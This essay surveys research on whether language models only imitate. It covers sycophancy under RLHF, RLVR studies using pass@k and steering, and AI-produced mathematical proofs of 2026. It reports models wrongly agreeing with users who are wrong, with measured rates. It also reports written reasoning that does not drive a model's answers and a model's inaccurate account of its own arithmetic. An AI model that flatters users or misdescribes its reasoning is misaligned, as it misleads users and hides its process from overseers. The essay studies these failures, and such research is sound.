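*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. Chandna and colleagues attribute failures of this kind in commercial products to training on feedback from users, which they distinguish from the judgments of hired raters.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. If all answers that agree have one score and all answers that correct the belief have another, the gap between the two scores under the Bradley–Terry model is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.6/0.4)²,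 which is 2.25. A model that agreed with such beliefs 20% of the time before training would then agree 36% of the time.

Training can make a model less sycophantic even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. When the pressure from training is weak, the direction of change depends on the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged across pairs, and lopsided pairs count heavily in that average. If raters preferred the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average would be slightly negative, and training would make the model less sycophantic.

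Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses higher scores on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest. Human feedback thus pushed toward the truth on most questions, but a model trained with RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than its SFT version.

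Raters' choices show only a weak preference for answers that agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three human preference datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But when users made false moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the answer that agreed more by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the one that agreed less.

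Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even if raters reward agreement only when the user is right, a model may learn a broader association between agreement and reward. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who rate answers to their own questions may themselves believe a mistaken claim in the question, and so prefer the answer that repeats it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how often 14 chat models endorsed claims they should have challenged. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user immediately before the message raised the overall rate by about 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points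 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

A user's dislike of being contradicted doesn't make their claim more likely to be true, so a model that agrees more when it sees signs of this dislike is responding to what will please, as the imitation argument predicts. But the lowest measured rates of sycophancy show that post-training need not produce much of it. Sycophancy is also weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Researchers often test for it by asking a neutral question and then repeating it with a wrong suggestion from the user. A model that answers correctly at first and then changes its answer had the information it needed.

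Replacing human raters with an AI judge can still train a model to agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on 20 such sets of instructions, one at a time, wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite value. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, wrongful agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

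### Selecting answers for what they mean

So far human feedback has appeared mainly as a source of error. Williams argues that it may also give a language model a connection to the world that pre-training does not. Williams starts from the idea that what counts as success for a system depends on which outcomes reinforced its behavior in the past. For example, frogs snap at small black flying things. Evolution preserved this habit because such things were usually nutritious, so a frog that catches a flying speck of dirt has failed, even though the speck is small and black.

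By the same reasoning, a base model's task is to predict text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear the news and most keep writing "Warsaw". A base model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" still succeeds at its task, because pre-training rewards whatever people usually write, whether or not it is true.

In RLHF, a person reads the answer, understands it and compares it with what they know. If they reject "Warsaw" because it is false, its falsity helps cause the change in the model's weights. The meaning of an answer is therefore part of the reason it earns more or less reward, whereas in pre-training meaning affects the model only through its correlation with what people write. Williams concludes that a model trained this way can have the task of giving appropriate and true answers. On Williams's account, the model's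 internal structures represent the world, and not merely patterns of words, if they match the world and that match explains its success at the task.

This replies directly to the octopus story. The octopus listened to two people, but neither ever told it that an answer was wrong. A model in RLHF gets such corrections from people who have senses and can act in the world. The reply also weakens the premise that people approve of answers only for sounding expert. Raters are often told to judge whether an answer is honest and helpful, and a rater who does this judges what the answer means.

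Williams does not claim that RLHF guarantees any of this. A model could meet the raters' standards by using associations between words, and a base model could represent the facts because doing so helps it predict text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, a base model might start from the true capital and adjust its answer. Williams proposes distinguishing these possibilities by shifting a model's activations to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs of names that most often occur together, such as Australia and Sydney, and seeing which change improves the answers more.

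A more serious difficulty is that the facts affect the reward only through the raters' beliefs. If the raters have not heard about Kraków either, they will reward "Warsaw", and RLHF, like pre-training, will not correct the mistake. The frog's case is different, because a speck of dirt does not nourish it, whatever anyone believes. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the reward models could score only plausibility. By Williams's own standard, this training gave the model the task of being convincing.

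Measurements of whether feedback has made a model more truthful can also be wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. In its acknowledgments, the paper thanks two researchers for pointing out that automatic scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, had overstated the improvement.

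### When approval tracks truth

In the earlier example with two answers, training raised the probability of the polished wrong answer from 40% to 83% because raters did not notice the error. Suppose that raters who do notice it choose as if the wrong answer's score were 0 instead of 2. If all raters notice, training lowers the wrong answer's probability from 40% to about 8%. If half notice, 73% of them choose the correct answer and 73% of the other raters choose the wrong one, so the choices split evenly. The fitted scores are then equal, and training leaves the wrong answer at 40%. In this example, feedback improves the model only if more than half of the raters notice the error.

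The raters' instructions also matter. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters' judgments: extending the developers' own preferences to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, and carrying authority because the raters represent the public. Approval is informative about truth in the second role, which requires raters to have relevant knowledge. To collect such evidence, developers can ask "Given what you know, is this true?" rather than "Which answer do you prefer?", which invites raters to express a taste. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for separate purposes, which would also help a reward model distinguish accurate answers from those that are only charming.

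Williams's argument is therefore strongest where raters can easily check an answer, as with simple arithmetic, a familiar fact or a short passage. Sometimes a program can check the answer instead, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The imitation argument is strongest where checking takes expertise or time that the raters lack, as with a long legal analysis or code with a subtle bug.

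Raters cannot check some statements at all, such as a language model's statements about its own consciousness. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where these statements come from, using small open models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the SFT examples. SFT made the model speak as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed its remaining claims to be conscious. Nobody compared these statements with the model's internal states at any stage, so the models learned what to say about their consciousness without feedback on whether it was true. Šekrst concludes that the denials are no better as evidence about consciousness than the claims they replaced.

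Even mostly accurate feedback does not determine which policy the model learns. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer the raters will believe" earn the same reward whenever the raters are right, just as different ways of adding can have the same loss in pre-training. When the raters are wrong, the second policy earns more, so their mistakes not only add noise but also reward the model for predicting the raters instead of the facts.

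## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: does it add anything new?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no raters, so it avoids their mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that RLVR has the same objective as RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The reward therefore depends on whether an answer is right, not on how it sounds.

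Defenders of the imitation argument can still say that RLVR only makes a model more likely to use what it already learned by imitation. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this claim.

### How a correct answer changes the model

In GRPO, a widely used version of RLVR, each round of training has four steps.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning before the final answer.
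2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 or 0.
3. The training procedure computes each attempt's *advantage*, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, using the rewards of the whole group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of the others less likely.

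If two attempts out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. Every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in any pointless detour on the way to a correct answer.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore has to start from a model that sometimes succeeds, which imitation provides. Wei argues in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that after imitation, a model does better by learning from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's.

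### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers test whether RLVR adds abilities by comparing a trained model with its base model on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt therefore has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts, since 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63.

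In practice nobody knows *p*, and a single set of *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, there are 252 ways to choose five, and 56 of these miss both correct ones. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

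*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The figures are percentages.

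| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model became much more reliable but solved slightly fewer problems overall. Another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, at least once. Its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

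Lucky guesses could inflate such results. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, the base model gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The base models also did well on programming problems when given many attempts, and guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

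Unlike RLVR, SFT increased the range of problems a model could solve, though it is the stage that most literally consists of imitation. A model that had copied long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through RLVR, so some of what the smaller model copied may have come from reinforcement learning.

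Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what current RLVR can achieve. They suggest that training rarely finds new methods because there are so many possible texts, and an attempt unlike what the base model would write is nearly always nonsense. They leave open whether RLVR would go further on a larger scale or with better exploration.

Their measure also favors the base model, because it counts a problem as solved if just one of 256 answers is correct, even if only the checker can tell which one. We wouldn't say that a student who needed that many guesses understood the problem. If the trained model gives the right answer the first time, it has at least learned to choose among answers the base model might write.

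### Problems that the base model never solves

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for much longer and reached a different conclusion. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Their graphs stop at 256 attempts, though, so a base model with a very small chance of success could look the same as one with none.

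Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started from the fact that a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, even though these are the problems it would have to learn from to extend its range. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times to find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They chose 20 of these problems and fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to them. They then ran ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty.

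Averaged over five models and three tests, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model's failures separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The total fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved. Chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions, since a model with a 1-in-256 chance of success per attempt fails all 256 attempts 37% of the time.

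The experiment shows that training can extend the range of problems a model solves, but not that RLVR can do so by itself, because each round included solutions to copy. A few dozen examples could hardly have contained the answers to 226 problems, so the models probably learned methods from them that then earned rewards on other problems.

### Where the trained model departs from its base

RLVR changes few of the thousands of next-token choices that make up a model's reasoning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version they had trained by RLVR. On 120 AIME problems, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the trained model 19.3%. The researchers then combined the two, using the trained model's token wherever the models' most likely next tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else.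 The models differed at about 4% of positions, and the combination was right 18.4% of the time, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training.

One of these tokens was the first word, which was nearly always "Alright" in the trained model's answers. Making the base model start with it too raised its score to 13.2%, achieving 35% of the gain from training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLVR mainly teaches mathematics. The word probably makes the base model more likely to produce the kind of text in which people work through a problem carefully.

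The later choices mattered more, and simple rules could not reproduce them. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its score fell to 4.5%. When they kept the same opening and then used the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models differed, the score was only 14.7%. Most of the substitutions in successful answers were ordinary changes of wording with no obvious connection to checking. Although the changes affected only 4% of tokens, that is about 250 choices in a typical answer of 6,200 tokens.

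With 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), the combined model also solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices are therefore useful even on problems it does not solve itself. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say this does not establish that RLVR creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

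Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied the same question using the models' activations in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used a trained model's activations to sort the sentences of its reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction that made the base model produce that kind of step when added to the base model's activations. They then let the base model write the answers, and used the trained model only to decide when to add a direction, which one, and how strongly.

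Researchers steered base models by adding directions to their activations. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the improvement over the base model on three mathematics tests, although the researchers changed the activations at only about 5–12% of tokens. On GSM8K, for example, the largest base model scored 69.5%, the steered model 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%. Adding random directions instead made the base model worse. For four models that had learned to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, steering recovered only 11% of the improvement.

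Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model *when* to use skills it already has, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning teaches new ones. Their conclusion about fine-tuning is less secure, because they may have failed to find the right directions. Their explanation of reinforcement learning leaves about a quarter of the improvement unaccounted for, and more on the harder tests. Knowing when to use a skill is also a large part of expertise. For example, one chess player may be better than another who knows the same tactics because she recognizes when to use them.

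### Counting in bits

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that language models still owe most of their abilities to imitation, by which he means pre-training and SFT. To support this, he measures improvement in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the probability of success. In his invented example, a network that writes random tokens completes a task with probability 10<sup>−100</sup>. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, a factor of 10<sup>97</sup>, or 322 bits. RLVR then raises it to 90%, a factor of 900, or about 10 bits.

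He gives two further reasons. First, every token of pre-training text provides some information, whereas an RLVR attempt of several thousand tokens is only marked right or wrong, which provides at most one bit. Second, the reward doesn't depend on whether people can read the reasoning, so if RLVR had transformed the models, their reasoning should have drifted much further from ordinary language than it has.

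Readers of his argument raised several objections. One was that bits differ in importance. Some of the information from pre-training is trivia, such as which pastry a bakery is famous for, and it matters much less than a general habit of reasoning, which might take few bits to specify. Another was that raising the chance of success from 10<sup>−100</sup> to 0.1% may be useless in practice, while raising it from 0.1% to 90% gets the task done. A third was that one can tell little from readable text about how far the computation behind it has changed, since mathematicians also write up new ideas in familiar words.

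Byrnes accepts that RLVR matters a great deal in practice, and that training can change a model's internal processing while its reasoning stays readable. But he argues that most of the knowledge in language models came from people, and that RLVR has adjusted it. He contrasts these models with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go through reinforcement learning alone. In his view, RLVR has not built a comparable body of knowledge.

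That seems right as a claim about origins, but the count in bits does little to support it. Most of the 322 bits go toward writing sentences instead of random tokens. By the same count, most of a mathematician's proof would come from having learned to read and write. The pass@k and steering results support the claim better, though they come from open models that are small by current standards.

### A problem with twenty steps

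Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−20</sup>. If RLVR raises the success rate per step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. A trillion attempts by the base model would have only about a one in a hundred million chance of including a success. Any pass@k test would therefore show only the trained model solving the problem, which is the kind of result *ProRL* reported.

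Byrnes would not call this a new way of solving the problem, because the base model could already take each step. His critics can answer that a pianist who plays each bar correctly one time in ten cannot play the piece. If understanding is a matter of ability, the critics are right, and the trained model can do something the base model can't.

On a model-based account, the answer depends on how the model reached 95%. Perhaps the base model could already recognize a correct step but rarely stopped to check. If it checked each step and retried wrong ones up to 28 times, it would get past 95% of the steps without any better idea of which step to take first. RLVR would then have taught it only to check and go back, much as Venhoff and colleagues suggest. But if the base model could not tell a correct step from a wrong one, training must have taught it the difference, which is closer to learning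 a principle. Pass@k gives the same result in both cases.

### Right answers without the reasoning

RLVR usually checks only the final answer, so a model can earn the reward whether or not its written reasoning led to that answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the reasoning affects the answer. They cut the reasoning off at each point, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the two probabilities are the same from the start, the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

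They trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, on 40 kinds of puzzles. The written reasoning's effect on the answer fell during training on 19 of them, and by the end it was close to zero on 18. For instance, on a task that involved rearranging a grid of numbers, the model's answers became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On puzzles where the reasoning had little effect, training the model to answer directly improved its accuracy about as much as training it to reason first, or more.

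The written reasoning on these puzzles is close to what the imitation argument describes, since it looks like an explanation but doesn't produce the answers. The model must have computed them some other way, perhaps through a shortcut or a sound method that it never wrote down. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the method it actually used, though that method worked.

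The problem also doesn't occur in all RLVR. Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the reasoning reliably became more important, presumably because the model could not solve those puzzles without it. Yu and colleagues prevented the problem by first fine-tuning the model on a few good examples of reasoning, or by adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer. With the added reward, accuracy was as high as with ordinary RLVR.

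### Changing the rules

If RLVR teaches something more general than a set of answers, a trained model should still do well when the rules change. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a card game in which the player must make 24 from four cards, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. A king, an 8, a 4 and a 2 make 24 under the training rule as 10 + 8 + 4 + 2, but the new rule requires a different solution, such as 13 × 2 − 8/4.

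The second task was to follow directions through a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly right". The researchers continued training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with either SFT or reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of card games won and of navigation steps taken correctly under the new rules.

| Task under new rules | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
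|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning on only the old rules improved performance under those rules but almost eliminated it under the new ones. The model had evidently learned to produce the old kind of answer regardless of the prompt. Reinforcement learning also used only the old rules, but it improved performance under both sets.

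The paper's title overstates these results. The gain in the card game was about 3 points, and the trained model still lost most of its games. Part of the advantage of reinforcement learning may be that it does less damage, because training a model on its own attempts changes it less than training it to copy someone else's answers. The researchers also had to start with some SFT, because without it the model did not keep to a format the checker could grade.

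Not all imitation generalizes this badly. Copying solutions to one narrow game under one rule is nearly the worst case for SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that SFT on a stronger model's reasoning can match or beat reinforcement learning in some cases, and proposes selecting better SFT data to close the gap.

Sutskever is less optimistic about how far reinforcement learning generalizes. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find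 and then generate more.

He also suspects that developers choose training tasks with public tests in mind, because they want good scores when they release a model. High scores would then partly reflect practice on similar problems. Patel suggested that pre-training might be another form of the 10,000 hours of practice, with that practice already somewhere in the text. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pre-training data.

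The comparison fits the small gains in the card game, where the model lost most of the time after a slight change to the rules. But the first student has learned more than a list of answers. Someone who has mastered every technique in a field can combine them in new ways to solve new problems. Drilling on known solutions cannot by itself account for the mathematical results of 2026, because those problems had no known solutions.

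## Results no human expert had produced

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. This suggests a simple argument against the view that language models only imitate, because a model cannot copy an answer that nobody has written.

Novelty alone proves little, since a program that picks words at random also writes sentences nobody has written. A model could also produce a new proof by imitating how experts write proofs, without copying any particular one. But a proof has to be correct as well as convincing. If a proof has 500 steps and a good imitation gets each step right 99% of the time, the whole proof would be right less than 1% of the time.

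A proof is also better evidence than an answer alone. A small model that Yu and colleagues trained on puzzles often gave right answers that did not depend on the reasoning it had written. In a proof, the written reasoning is the answer, and someone can check every step.

### The results of 2026

The *unit distance problem* asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than *n*. For every fixed δ above 0, it would stay below *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> once *n* was large enough. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample, an infinite family of arrangements with *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> such pairs for a fixed δ above 0. Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes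 the announcement as a shock to mathematicians. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof to outside mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a 19-page companion paper.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing open problems. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all ten solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and afterward the model translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

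In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, the release started a heated dispute about how much human mathematicians had contributed. The result is hard to use as evidence about the model until someone settles that dispute.

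On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute. Even if each group settled a different problem, the model settled only about 9% of the problems it attempted. About 42% of the manuscripts have a Lean version. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of the manuscripts unreadable and counts at least three that OpenAI withdrew and twelve that it corrected.

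One of these manuscripts is about multiplying matrices, square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The model lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, in 13 pages. The proof considers every measure of a certain kind in Volker Strassen's theory and shows that none of them gives matrix multiplication a size above *n*<sup>9/4</sup>. Strassen's theory then guarantees that suitable algorithms exist, but the proof does not construct a practical one, as Xie (2026) explains in *What the Machine Invented*. In November, OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

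On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and also covers a wider class of functions. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library have certified it, according to *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts cannot follow the outline Alpöge posted, and one told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". The magazine's *Transformation* reports that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model, though Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

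### How the quasi-Riemann proof works

Experts have studied one of the October results closely enough to explain it. The *Riemann zeta function* starts from the sum ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s*. Its zeros, the values of *s* at which the function is zero, determine how irregularly the primes are spread. The zeros that matter here all have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts are all exactly 1/2. The weaker *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is only that none of them is above some fixed number θ less than 1.

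If the hypothesis holds for a given θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is wrong by at most about *x*<sup>θ</sup>. There are about 5 × 10<sup>77</sup> primes below 10<sup>80</sup>. The model proved the hypothesis for θ = 7/8, which limits the error in the estimate of that number to about 10<sup>70</sup>, while θ = 1/2 would limit it to about 10<sup>40</sup>. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

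The main paper is 199 pages long, and a companion paper that people edited proves the weaker limit of 11/12. Both concern the Möbius function, μ(*n*), which is 1 if *n* is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if that number is odd, and 0 if some prime divides *n* more than once. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(5) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. If the positive and negative values cancel enough that the sum of μ(*n*) up to *D* stays below about *D*<sup>θ</sup>, the zeta function has no zeros beyond θ. Such a bound is hard to prove because the signs of μ seem to follow no usable pattern. The outline below, based on Xie's account, shows how the proof gets around this.

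1. It turns one sum into many. For each *u* in a large range, it multiplies every μ(*n*) by the *sextic residue symbol* χ<sub>*n*</sub>(*u*), which is either 0 or a complex number whose sixth power is 1. If *u* is the sixth power of a prime *p*, then χ<sub>*n*</sub>(*u*) = χ<sub>*n*</sub>(*p*)⁶ = 1 unless *p* divides *n*, so the new sum is nearly a copy of the original. If *k* of the sums are copies, and the squares of all the sums' sizes add up to at most *B*, then the original sum is at most √(*B*/*k*). It is therefore enough to bound the family as a whole.
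2. A standard technique called Poisson summation rewrites the family using *Gauss sums*, which add up the values of a residue symbol after rotating each by a different angle. A known identity then merges μ(*n*) and a sextic Gauss sum into a cubic Gauss sum, so the unpredictable signs disappear.
3. Cubic Gauss sums are the coefficients of a highly symmetrical function, the cubic theta function, whose theory dates from the 1970s. Its symmetry turns the sextic symbols into quadratic ones, which can only be 1, −1 or 0.
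4. For quadratic symbols, mathematicians already had an inequality strong enough to bound the whole family. The general inequality for sextic symbols is too weak.

The calculation takes place in a larger number system that contains a cube root of 1, and the result carries over to the ordinary zeta function.

The key idea was to place the Möbius sum in a family that the theory of cubic Gauss sums could handle. People developed every major tool used in these steps. According to Quanta Magazine (2022), Roger Heath-Brown's work on cubic Gauss sums had stalled for two decades before Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł took it up. They developed their tools for a different problem, and Dunn says in Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* that seeing them in the model's proof was "unexpected".

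Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. Xie similarly calls the proof a combination "leaning new", having found no earlier use of the cubic theta function's symmetry to bound sums of μ. Xie used Claude to compare the proof with the literature and treats this judgment as provisional. In the same assessment, Xie judges the additional work that improved the limit from 11/12 to 7/8 to be incremental.

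Other mathematicians quickly built on the proof. Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, used quartic Gauss sums in a different number system to get a shorter proof, though only for θ = 599/600. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered 7/8 slightly, to 0.8748867. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) reports that Cureton and Thorner used a system called AxiomProver to prove a version with θ = 31/32 for the counterparts of the zeta function in all other number systems of this kind. The proof contains a method, since a lucky string of steps would be hard to adapt in so many directions.

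### Recombining human methods

A defender of the imitation view can reply that the model only recombined what people had written. Some apparent discoveries have involved even less. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls the backlash in October 2025 after OpenAI researchers announced mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5 that were existing solutions the model had found in published papers. Xie also found several manuscripts in the October 2026 release that closely follow earlier work without citing it. In one case, a summary of the model's reasoning cites a related study six times, but the finished paper never mentions it.

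Retrieval does not explain the unit distance result or the quasi-Riemann proof. The mathematician Tim Gowers said that the unit distance result "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he does not think any human should get credit for the solution. Dunn and Radziwiłł had built some of the tools used in the quasi-Riemann proof but had not seen this way to use them. A model that chose each step for its resemblance to what experts write in similar places would have had little to imitate, because as far as Xie could find, no expert had used the cubic theta function for this purpose.

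The existing literature was sometimes misleading. Quanta Magazine describes an AI finding a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had claimed could not exist. Similarly, a model that repeated the prevailing opinion about matrix multiplication would have given the exponent as 2.

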